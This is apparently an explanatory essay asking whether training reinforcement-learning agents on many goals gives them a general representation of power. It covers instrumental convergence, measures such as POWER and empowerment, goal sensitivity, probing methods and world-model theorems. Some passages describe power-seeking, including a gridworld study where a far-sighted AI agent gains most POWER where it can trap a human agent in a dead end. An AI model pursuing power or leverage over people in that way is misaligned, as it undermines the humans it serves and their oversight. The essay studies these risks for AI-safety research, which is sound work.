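# Does training on many goals give AI agents a general representation of power?

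## The question and the ideas it rests on

A goal-conditioned agent has a single policy that takes its current situation and a goal as input, and it acts differently when the goal changes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, have trained such agents to move objects with robot arms, find their way through mazes and play games. Some states and resources help with many goals. For AI safety, this raises the question of whether training on many goals gives an agent a general representation of power, and perhaps a tendency to seek it. Power here means roughly how much the agent could achieve from its current state.

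An agent in a crafting game might be assigned a different item to make at the start of each round, such as a table, a wooden sword or a stone pickaxe. Most of the items need wood. After enough rounds, a good agent will fetch wood whenever the item requires it, but this doesn't show what the agent has learned about wood. It might have learned separate recipes, many of which happen to start with gathering wood. Or it might have learned something that no single recipe contains, that having wood is useful whatever item comes next. It might even have learned to gather wood in rounds where the item needs none.

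Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, turned the survival game Craftax into a benchmark, CraftaxGC, with 512 goals. Some goals are to have a certain quantity of an item (five pieces of wood), some are to have a tool (a diamond pickaxe), and others are to be in a certain place (next to a tree, or on the fifth level of the dungeon). Many of these goals are mutually exclusive. An agent cannot have exactly four pieces of wood and exactly five at the same time, so a fifth piece hinders the four-piece goal but helps with others. Any general value of wood must therefore be an average over goals, and it depends on the goal distribution, meaning which goals are included and how often each one comes up.

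### Reward, value and the critic

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. The state is the situation at a given step, including where the agent is, what it is carrying and what is around it. An action is a move the agent can make, and a policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, now usually a neural network. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent gets more reward.

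Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so that the total, or return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a task with a single reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.99. An agent that finishes in 15 steps earns 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and an agent that takes 17 steps earns about 0.84. (One can also read the discount as a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step.)

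The value function V(s) is the return that an agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. Suppose an agent needs 17 steps to make a pickaxe if it starts with nothing, but only 15 if it starts in the same place with wood. Murphy calculates that the wood raises the value of the state from 0.84 to 0.86, although the agent never received a reward for wood. A value function therefore contains information about what helps the agent reach a goal, even when only the goal itself is rewarded.

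A related function, the action-value function Q(s, a), measures how good it is to take action a in state s. Many agents consist of two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how well things will go from a given state or after a given action. During training, the actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

### Training on many goals

To train one agent on many goals, researchers replace the single reward function with a separate one for each goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact code, which the network takes as input, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. The critic now estimates Q(s, a, g), with the goal g as a third input. At the start of each episode (one run of the game), the training program draws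 a goal for the agent to pursue. Only the reward changes from goal to goal. The rules of the world stay the same, so what the agent learns about them in one episode holds in all the others.

Most early attempts fail, and an agent that earns reward only for success learns very little from a failure. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by relabelling attempts with different goals. It gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it how to hit a target there. The method therefore stores each attempt with its original goal, then stores it again with a goal the agent did reach, recomputing the rewards to match. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects only the player's choices, not how the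 puck moves on the ice. The method requires only that the learning algorithm be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about a goal from actions the agent chose for some other reason.

A single episode can serve several goals in this way. In an example from Matthews and colleagues, a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist is also a successful walk to the dentist, and if it crosses the road to the gym, it also provides useful information for that trip. In the crafting game, an episode that began as a search for coal and ended with a pack full of wood teaches the agent how to get wood. The method Matthews and colleagues use is the extreme case, because it uses every step to update the estimates for every goal in the set.

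With relabelling, the agent also learns from goals it wasn't told to pursue, which matters for any measurement of power. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that early in training, the goals it learns from are mostly ones that even a random agent would reach, and harder ones come later. If a network does learn an average over goals, it may be an average over this changing mixture rather than over the goals its designers chose.

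### Where the hypothesis comes from

The idea that different goals call for the same means is older than most of this work. Bostrom (2012) named it the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, building on two papers by Stephen Omohundro. According to the thesis, attaining several things would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is one the agent has for its own sake. The shared means he discusses are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

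Bostrom described many agents with different final goals but reasons to pursue the same means. He expected more intelligent agents to be better at recognising those reasons. A goal-conditioned agent, by contrast, is one network that pursues many goals in turn. If a resource such as wood is useful for most of those goals, the training data already contains the pattern Bostrom described, and the network could learn it as a statistical regularity without reasoning about means and ends.

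Two passages only suggest that this might happen. The earlier one is a sentence about Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) in the related-work survey of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues, a paper better known for its theorems about when the best policies seek power. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul and colleagues proposed a single network to estimate the value V(s, g) of any state s for any goal g. These values can be pictured as a table with a row for every state and a column for every goal. Schaul and colleagues expected the columns to share structure, and they designed the network to use that structure to fill in cells for which it had no data. Turner and colleagues took the regularities that such a network learns as a sign that some states are valuable for many different reward functions, and so are powerful; the rows for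 these states would have high values in nearly every column.

That inference is shaky, because sharing high rows is only one of many ways columns can resemble each other. Schaul and colleagues start from the observation that nearby goals have similar values. For example, a state close to one corner of a room is also close to the spot beside that corner. On a circular track where the agent can move either way, every position has the same average distance to the others, so all positions have equal power. Goals that lie side by side still have nearly identical columns. A network could fully exploit that similarity without learning anything about power, because power does not vary along the track.

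The second suggestion came from Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, who had computed the power of each position in gridworlds, small mazes made of square cells. A reader discussing that work asked whether agents that find the same states useful would also rely on the same concepts. For example, if standing at the centre of an area helps with most goals, it is more useful for an agent to track its distance from the centre than the colour of the floor. Harris agreed, and added that he suspected a link between power and how general a neural network's learned features are. Turner and colleagues had only remarked on states of the environment, while Harris was speculating about what forms inside a network. His calculations could not test this idea because he worked out the best possible behaviour for each goal directly, without training a network.

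### Four claims about power

The claim that an agent "represents" power could mean several things, some much stronger than others. We can compare the agent to a taxi driver, since every passenger sets a new goal. The power of a place is then roughly how quickly a taxi starting there could reach the destinations passengers ask for.

Power is *recoverable* if someone can compute it from behaviour. With a year of the driver's trip records, an analyst could work out the average journey time from every taxi rank in the city and find the best-placed one. The analyst does the arithmetic, and the driver may know only many individual routes. Similarly, a researcher can start an artificial agent in the same state under many different goals and average the scores. This can be done with any agent that accepts many goals, so it reveals little about what the agent computes internally. A network that takes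 one goal at a time has to work out what to do about that goal, but it doesn't have to compute the average as well.

Power is *encoded* if one can read it from the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce as they process an input. The driver who can tell a friend that the station is better placed than the harbour has this information, but he may never use it when he drives. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example in a small network. The network takes in three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units, which hold i + j, i + j + k and k respectively. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. One can therefore read i + j from the first unit, but replacing that unit's value with any other number would not change the output.

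Power is *used* if it affects what the agent chooses. Suppose the driver goes through a large junction because it offers other routes if a road is closed. He is using his knowledge of how places connect entirely for the passenger's benefit. Bostrom gives a similar example when he objects to calling convergent means "drives". Filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals because it keeps them out of trouble, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

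Power is *sought* if the agent pursues it beyond what its goal needs. For example, a driver might take a passenger from one suburb to the next through the city centre, which takes ten minutes longer, because he likes to be somewhere central. In the crafting game, an agent might stop to chop wood on its way to a goal that requires none. Such a detour is weak evidence of this on its own, since an agent might also chop wood because its training left it clumsy, or because it cannot tell in advance whether it will need the wood.

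### Probes, interventions and transfer

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. To look for power, they would record the activations in many states, compute the power of each state separately, fit the probe on some of the states and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that the rest of the network never accesses. The probe could also succeed by detecting something simpler that correlates with power, such as the amount of wood in the pack. If the probe fails, the information may be absent or may be in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

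To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers intervene by altering the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In one version, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, they train a linear probe for the property, erase from the activations whatever the probe relied on, then train a new probe and repeat. According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), interventions may leave enough of the property behind for the network to recover it, or they may damage other properties that go along with it. If erasing "power" also erases the wood count, a change in behaviour is no evidence about power in particular. Probes are still needed alongside interventions, because a part of the network may influence the output without carrying the property in any readable form. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice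 Versa* (2025) therefore argues for testing both whether a probe can read the property and whether the network uses it.

Transfer tests evaluate a network on goals it never trained on, without examining its internals. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the possible goals in a small gridworld and tested it on the other half. A network can do well on this test by interpolating, because almost every new goal is close to one it trained on. They also ran a harder test in a four-room maze, with all the training goals in the first three rooms and all the test goals in the fourth. During training, the network had started from the fourth room but never had a goal there. A network that passes this test must have learned something that carries over from one goal to another. It could have learned which states are powerful, but learning the layout of the maze would work equally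 well.

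## How power is measured, and what it has to do with reaching goals

Researchers need a numerical measure of power before they can look for it inside a network. Several measures exist, and they can differ on which of two states gives an agent more power. All of them build on reachability, which is whether, how soon or how reliably an agent can get from one state to another.

A maze with six states is enough to compare them. The agent starts at a junction, J, where it can wait, go left to a dead end, L, or go right to a hub, H. From H it must move to one of three other dead ends, X, Y or Z. It cannot leave a dead end, and every move works as intended.

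The crudest way to measure power is to count the states an agent can still reach after a given action. Turner and colleagues define the set of reachable states as those the agent still has some chance of reaching. Going left leaves only L, going right leaves H, X, Y and Z, and waiting leaves all six. (Some methods for limiting side effects penalize an agent for losing options in this way.) But a count treats a state that the agent reaches once in a million attempts the same as one it can easily reach.

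Measuring how often the agent would succeed is more informative. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the six states, and the agent must be there after exactly two steps. A perfect agent starting from J always succeeds. It waits twice if the goal is J, waits and then moves if the goal is L or H, and goes through H if the goal is X, Y or Z. From H it succeeds only if the goal is X, Y or Z, because it can't stay at H or go back. From L it succeeds only if the goal is L. Its average success rate is therefore 1 from J, 1/2 from H and 1/6 from L.

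### POWER: the best an agent could do, averaged over rewards

Turner and colleagues generalise this average and call it POWER. In their version a goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state, so an agent may care about many states at once. V*(s) is the return from state s under the best possible policy for R. The definition is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

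where the average runs over reward functions drawn from a stated distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for starting in s, which it had no say in. The discounts on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the factor in front cancels this growth. The result is the average reward per future step, with nearer steps counting for more, that a perfect agent could earn.

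To apply this to the maze, let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. An agent at L has no choice and gets 1/2. An agent at H picks the best of three dead ends and gets 3/4. At J, the result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If γ is close to 1, the agent cares about where it settles, which can be J, L, X, Y or Z, so it gets 5/6. If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. The agent can choose J, L or H, so it gets 3/4, the same as at H.

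*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) mapped this effect in a maze with 31 open cells. The cells with the most POWER were the local junctions for a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01) and those near the centre of the whole maze for a far-sighted one.

Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze, representing a human and a powerful AI, with unrelated rewards. The human agent learned its best policies first, and the AI agent learned its own in response. The human agent's POWER depended on where the AI agent stood. In one comparison, with the human agent in the same cell and γ = 0.1, it was 0.680 when the AI agent was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent was at a junction. Across all joint positions, the two agents' POWER had a correlation of −0.54. They also tried forbidding the agents to share a cell. A far-sighted AI agent then had the most POWER where it could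 trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. So an agent's power may depend on which other agents are present and what they can do, as well as on its own position.

All of these numbers assume perfect play. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the policies an agent would actually follow. Their example has five end states, two of which lie behind actions so rare that the agent will almost certainly never find them. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ close to 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. The two versions can also differ on which direction gives more POWER. A perfect agent has more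 on the side with the hidden end states, while an ordinary agent has more on the other side. Running a trained network on many goals measures the second version, so the result reflects the network's skill as well as the structure of its environment.

The most powerful state is also not always the best one to visit. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where the agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a state with a POWER of 2/3. For two thirds of reward functions, the agent should choose the state with less POWER, because going through the other would be a detour.

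### Empowerment: how much an agent's choices can tell an observer

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that doesn't mention goals at all. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future state. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give the original definition as

empowerment(s) = max I(A; Sₙ | S₀ = s),

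where A is a sequence of n actions, Sₙ is the state after the last of them, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing action sequences at random.

We can think of empowerment as signalling. Suppose the agent sends a message to a friend who sees only where it ends up after two steps. From J the agent can send six messages, one for each state it can reach, which is log₂ 6 or about 2.58 bits. From H it can send three, or about 1.58 bits. From L it can send only one, which carries no information, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If moves sometimes fail, the friend will sometimes misread the message, so empowerment is lower.

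Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary. With one step instead of two, J and H both have an empowerment of 1.58 bits. They also give a case where empowerment never settles as the number of steps grows, because it alternates between one value for odd numbers and another for even numbers. The original measure also depends only on the final state. Suppose two travellers will each pass through one of two towns and end up in one of two cities. One can combine any town with any city, while the other's choice of town fixes the city. Their empowerment is the same, but the first has more control over the journey. Measuring information about the whole path would fix this. Several later versions of empowerment change the horizon or what the observer sees, and researchers have estimated empowerment for agents built on language models.

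### Goal sensitivity, and why a fixed policy hides power

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, connect these measures to training on many goals. They do it through goal sensitivity, which is how much better a policy does at a goal when given that goal than when given a random one. Write q(g | g′) for the agent's score on goal g when its instructions are to pursue g′. Goal sensitivity is then

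C = the average of [q(g | g) − q(g | g′)],

with g and g′ drawn independently from the goal distribution.

In the maze, q(g | g′) is the probability that an agent told to reach g′ is at g after two steps. The agent has to be somewhere after two steps, so if we add up these probabilities over all six possible g, we get exactly 1. Divided by the six goals, that is an average of 1/6. This holds whatever g′ is, wherever the agent starts and however good or bad its policy is. The part of goal sensitivity that comes from random instructions is therefore always 1/6, which gives

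average success = C + 1/6,

or C + 1/N in a world with N states. The perfect agent has a goal sensitivity of 5/6 at the junction, 1/3 at the hub and 0 at L.

An agent that ignores its goal might always head for X or wander at random. The same sum gives it an average success of 1/6 from each of the junction, the hub and L, so the three states look equally good. States also looked equally good for Turner and colleagues' random agent, which earned only the mean reward.

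Suppose a network has learned, for each state in a maze, the probabilities of where a random walker will be some time later. These probabilities contain a lot of information about the maze, but averaging them over all possible destinations gives the same constant for every state, because they always add up to 1. The average can reflect power only when the policy changes with the goal. Each goal's probability then comes from a different policy, so the probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

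Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, in worlds without chance, a state's empowerment equals log(1 + N × C*), where C* is the highest goal sensitivity that any policy could have from that state. For the junction, 1 + 6 × 5/6 is 6, which again gives 2.58 bits. The formula also matches the empowerment of the hub and L. So when all states are equally likely goals and the goal is due at a fixed time, the two measures rank the states in the same order.

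### Three ways to score a goal

The result so far depends on when the agent has to be at its goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish three common rules. Under *exact timing*, which the maze uses, the agent succeeds if it is at the goal after exactly K steps. With a *persistent goal*, it earns a reward every time it is there, and later visits count for less. With an *opportunity window*, it needs to reach the goal only once within K steps.

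The choice of rule can change what the agent should do. In their example, an agent wants to cross a river. It can walk over the bridge, which takes three steps and always works, or jump, which usually fails. A failed jump ends the attempt. Suppose a jump succeeds 8% of the time from where the agent stands and 10% of the time one step further on. Let γ be 0.5 and K be 2.

- With a persistent goal, the agent should take the bridge. It arrives two steps later than it would by jumping at once, but 0.5², or 0.25, is still much better than 0.08.
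- Under exact timing, the bridge takes too long. The agent should walk one step and then jump, for a 10% chance of being across on time.
- With an opportunity window, it should jump immediately. That is worth 0.08, whereas a 10% chance one step later is worth only 0.05.

In a world without chance, the shortest path is best under both the persistent goal and the opportunity window. The difference still matters for how people train and test agents. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that the simplest form of hindsight relabelling, which replaces the original goal with the final state of an attempt, fits exact timing. Other popular methods assume a persistent goal.

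Their Theorem 5.1 states that average success equals goal sensitivity plus 1/N, both under exact timing and with a persistent goal. The argument for the persistent goal is almost the same as before. With their scaling of the reward, the agent's score is the probability that it is at the goal when a clock stops at a random moment. The agent is in only one state at that moment, so the probabilities across goals again add up to 1.

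This argument fails when there is an opportunity window, because an agent can pass through several states in the allotted time. In the maze, an agent that always goes right and then on to X visits both H and X, so it scores 2/6 from the junction even though it ignores its goal. An agent stuck at L scores 1/6. A fixed policy's scores therefore reflect some of the difference between the states.

Average success is still at least N/(N − 1) times goal sensitivity. For example, an agent that starts at the junction, heads straight for each goal and has two steps to get there has a goal sensitivity of 13/18, or about 0.72, because it also scores for H on the way to X, Y or Z. The theorem guarantees an average success of at least 0.87, and the true figure is 1. The policy with the highest goal sensitivity also isn't always the best one. In a counterexample from Modirshanechi and colleagues, the best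 route to one goal leads through another. A policy that takes a worse but direct route has higher goal sensitivity, because it no longer reaches the other goal by accident.

The equality also requires a finite number of states, with every state a goal and all goals equally likely. Practical goals often specify only part of a state. In CraftaxGC, an agent that stands next to a tree with five pieces of wood in its pack has met two goals at once. Scores there needn't add up to 1, and an agent that ignores its goal could do well on average by standing in the right place with a full pack. An experimenter might mistake that high average for power. Goal sensitivity guards against this mistake by subtracting the score under random goals.

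### When some goals are more likely than others

Changing the goal distribution can reverse the order of L and the hub, even in the same maze. If the goal is L with probability 0.9, and X, Y or Z with probability 1/30 each, L has an average success of 0.9 and the hub has 0.1.

| Start | Success, equal goals | Goal sensitivity, equal goals | Empowerment | Success, mostly L | Goal sensitivity, mostly L |
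|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction J | 1 | 5/6 | 2.58 bits | 1 | 0.19 |
| Hub H | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Dead end L | 1/6 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.9 | 0 |

Empowerment stays the same, because it doesn't depend on goals. Goal sensitivity changes, but it is still 0 at L. An agent there usually succeeds because the goal is where it already is, and its actions make no difference. When goals aren't equally likely, Modirshanechi and colleagues can no longer prove that success equals goal sensitivity plus a constant. They show only that the gap between the two lies between the probability of the least likely goal and that of the most likely one. In this example that range is 0 to 0.9, so it constrains the gap very little.

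POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues observe that if only one state ever carries a reward, that state has the most POWER, even if the agent can never leave it. A claim that a network represents power is therefore incomplete without a goal distribution. A network trained mostly on L might learn to assign L a high value. An experimenter who tested it for power with all goals weighted equally would then find the wrong ordering and could mistakenly conclude that it had learned no average over goals.

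Measured power depends on the goal distribution, but once the agent has a goal, the average over goals is irrelevant to what it should do. An agent told to reach L goes left. It has no reason to go right, even if its critic contains everything needed to work out that H has more power when all goals are weighted equally.

### Influence that is no use for any goal

Empowerment doesn't take goals into account, so it can be high even when an agent can't achieve any of its goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that controls which buttons work for a human. The human has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. In the first setting, the human can flip any of seven switches, but none of them affects the goals. At each step the human has eight options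 (flip one of the seven or do nothing) and so can produce 8³ different histories, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. In the second setting, the switches don't work but the human can reach every goal, and empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the human's empowerment would therefore choose the first setting, where the human can't reach any goal.

This is consistent with the exact formula that links empowerment to goal sensitivity, because the formula assumes that every state is a goal. The switch settings are states that nobody wants, and the more of them there are, the more the two measures differ.

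Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place a third quantity, goal revelation, between success and empowerment. It measures how much an observer could learn about the agent's goal by watching what happens. Goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, and a high enough rate of success guarantees some of it, but it doesn't guarantee success. For example, with two possible goals, an interface might deliver the right one 90% of the time. If its wires are then swapped so that each request produces the other outcome, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, although the human never gets what they asked for. The swap does change goal sensitivity, which by definition falls from 0.45 to −0.45 because the human would do better with the opposite request.

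These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a goal and no wires were crossed, which should favour agreement. The rankings were clearly correlated, but empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in only 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the guarantee derived from success did so in 41.8%. A probe that finds one of these quantities in a network may therefore have found something rather different from the others.

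### Having options and using them

Ji and colleagues distinguish two kinds of empowerment. *Potential empowerment* is what an agent could do from a state if it used its options as well as possible. This is Klyubin's quantity, extended to policies that react to what happens along the way. *Effective empowerment* is the information that a particular set of policies actually transmits. In their example, a hiker at the top of a mountain who can take any of several trails down has high potential empowerment, while one who does take different trails on different days has high effective empowerment.

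At the junction in the maze, potential empowerment is 2.58 bits for any agent. An agent that always goes left has an effective empowerment of 0 there, since its behaviour never varies, while an agent that correctly pursues each of the six goals has an effective empowerment of 2.58 bits. Training on many equally likely goals pushes an agent towards varying its behaviour with the goal, because better average success means higher goal sensitivity. It doesn't directly reward the agent for being in a state with high potential empowerment. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment itself, measured over two steps, would wait at the junction forever, whereas a good goal-conditioned agent waits there only when its goal requires it.

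Methods that teach an agent distinguishable "skills" also raise effective empowerment. In these methods, the agent receives a random code and learns to behave so that an observer could guess it. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that such skills help with goals only if the observer bases its guess on the right information. An observer that sees whole paths can easily tell apart skills that take different paths to the same final state, but those skills are useless for reaching a goal at an exact time.

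Ji and colleagues prove that states with high potential empowerment are central in a specific sense. Each policy has a record of how often the agent would visit every state. The more these records can differ from a single central one, the higher the potential empowerment of the starting state. In one gridworld, the agent can pick up a key at the top of a hallway that opens closed parts of the world. The agent that seeks potential empowerment fetches the key first and then goes to the middle of the room, so the most central state includes what the agent holds as well as where it is. In another gridworld, two rooms connect through a narrow door, and a far-sighted agent's potential empowerment is highest around the door.

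Ji and colleagues also prove that empowerment helps with rewards the agent learns about only later, provided that there are finitely many states and the reward prior favours none of them. In that case, the average reward from choosing the best available skill is at least a fixed multiple of the information that the skills carry. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't rank states. In one of their examples, the agent can reliably reach two outcomes from one state, while from another it can aim at three but often misses. The first state has more empowerment, but the second gives better results on average once the reward is known. When the reward prior favours certain states, the connection can fail entirely, much as it did when most goals were at L. It can also fail in continuous worlds, where an agent may have an unlimited number of distinguishable skills that all lead to nearly the same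 state.

Until recently, agents that sought potential empowerment mostly operated in small worlds like these. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained them in larger ones. Their method uses two policies. The first learns skills, and the method estimates a state's empowerment from how distinguishable those skills are when started from that state. The second policy gets this estimate as its reward and learns to reach states where the estimate is high. In each training episode, this power-seeking policy acts first, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over. Ji, Lin and colleagues describe this as accruing empowerment and then spending it.

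In Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run after a billion steps, with no reward from the game. The best earlier methods based on curiosity or similar internal rewards had reached about 5.5. The agents gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. They killed or dodged zombies and skeletons, and early in training they walled themselves in with plants and tables when enemies came. Agents rewarded for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft anything complex.

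It would be hard to ask for a clearer picture of an artificial agent that seeks power for its own sake, but these agents were rewarded for exactly that. A goal-conditioned agent gets no such reward, and if it came to behave in the same way, the cause would have to lie elsewhere. The designers also decided what counted as power. In Craftax-Classic they measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, partly because an agent with full control over its own health would also have learned to harm itself. An agent rewarded for control over the contents of its pack can be expected to fill it. (The published examples of tool use and house-building each come from a single training run, although the achievement counts cover five.)

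This choice changed the behavior of a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When Ji, Lin and colleagues measured empowerment over everything in the arena, including the robot's own joints, the robot walked to the middle and stayed there. When they measured empowerment over the ball's position alone, the robot walked to the ball.

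## What a policy that can reach many goals must contain

Calculating any of these measures of power requires knowing the transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Harris knew them for his mazes because he had built the mazes. A goal-conditioned network starts without them and may not need them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can behave intelligently without an internal description of its surroundings.

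Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that some agents can't avoid learning such a description. If an agent does well enough at a rich enough set of goals, its choices alone determine the transition probabilities to within a known error. They call an approximate table of these probabilities a world model. (The term is loose. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world model.)

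### Goals in sequence

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must always see the full state and be able to reach every state from every other state. The six-state maze from the previous section doesn't qualify, because an agent that enters a dead end can never leave.

The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues build longer goals by putting simple ones in order, and call the number of sub-goals the depth. They also join goals with "or", as in their example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should look for the engineer.

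For every goal with a depth of at most n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability, where δ is the failure rate. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds at a goal 60% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The definition doesn't restrict the agent's training or architecture, but the proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation.

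### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to learn this number from an agent. She gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can take action A now and then have the gate open *at most six* times in ten pulls, or take action B now and then have it open *more than six* times in ten pulls. There is no time limit, and the agent can always return to the lever for the next pull, so its chance of success depends only on the gate.

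The gate has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a good agent starts with B. If the experimenter changes "six" to "seven" in both options, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, and a good agent starts with A. The switch from B to A shows that the median number of openings is seven, which puts the probability that a pull opens the gate near 0.7. Nobody has to pull the lever, because the experimenter needs only the agent's first action under each version of the goal.

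A less reliable agent can switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch at six, seven or eight, which gives estimates from 0.6 to 0.8. More pulls narrow this range, because the share of pulls that open the gate tends to be closer to the true probability.

Asking about N pulls takes a goal of depth 2N + 1. For an estimate P̂ of a transition probability P, the theorem guarantees

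|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 at n = 51 (25 pulls) and 0.053 at n = 201 (100 pulls). Even for a poor agent with δ = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.053 if the agent can handle goals as deep as n = 1,801. To recover the whole table, the experimenter repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the gate opens only 1% of the time, the bound at n = 201 and δ = 0.1 is also about 0.01, so the agent may treat the gate as if it never opens. That could matter a great deal for power if the gate is the only way into a large part of the environment.

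### Goals that require no model

Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that agents that care only about the next step don't need a world model. Suppose an agent always pulls a lever, rather than pressing a button, when it wants the gate open at the next step. We can infer that the lever works at least as often as the button, but both might work 1% of the time or 99%. The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so even a perfect policy for immediate goals doesn't let us narrow down any single probability.

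The either-or questions about how often something happens force the agent to know the odds. Looking further ahead isn't enough by itself. If an agent only has to reach a given state *eventually*, it can succeed with certainty by moving at random, because every state is reachable and time doesn't count. It would score perfectly on all such goals without knowing anything about where its actions lead.

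This limits what the theorem implies for ordinary goal-conditioned agents. No goal in CraftaxGC requires the agent to bet on how often an action will work. Discounts and time limits give such an agent a reason to learn efficient routes, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem is a closer fit for agents that take instructions in temporal logic, a formal language for goals like "eventually A, then B". Richens and colleagues point out that several such agents already generalise to instructions they haven't seen.

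An agent's policy for one goal gives limited information about its environment. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ ways to assign an action to every state, so learning which one an agent uses provides at most about 46 bits. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that the best policy for any reward function over states provides exactly this much to someone who initially knows nothing about the environment, unless the reward is the same everywhere. But this environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, and 46 bits can't specify them with any precision. The same agent's policies for many goals provide the remaining information.

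### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. They also used simpler questions, such as whether the agent would rather try to get the gate to open five times in a row or to stay shut three times in a row.

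Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any δ below 1, but the method still worked. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth up to 200. When Richens and colleagues compared agents by n, the greatest depth at which an agent still did well on average, the error fell roughly as 1/√n, as in the theorem.

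Deeper questions couldn't make up for a lack of experience. For agents that had seen only 500 steps, the average error was 0.157 at depth 50 and 0.155 at depth 600. At those depths, the questions were mostly revealing the agents' mistakes about the environment. This fits another result in the paper, that the same procedure recovers an agent's beliefs if the agent is competent by the standards of those beliefs rather than in the real environment.

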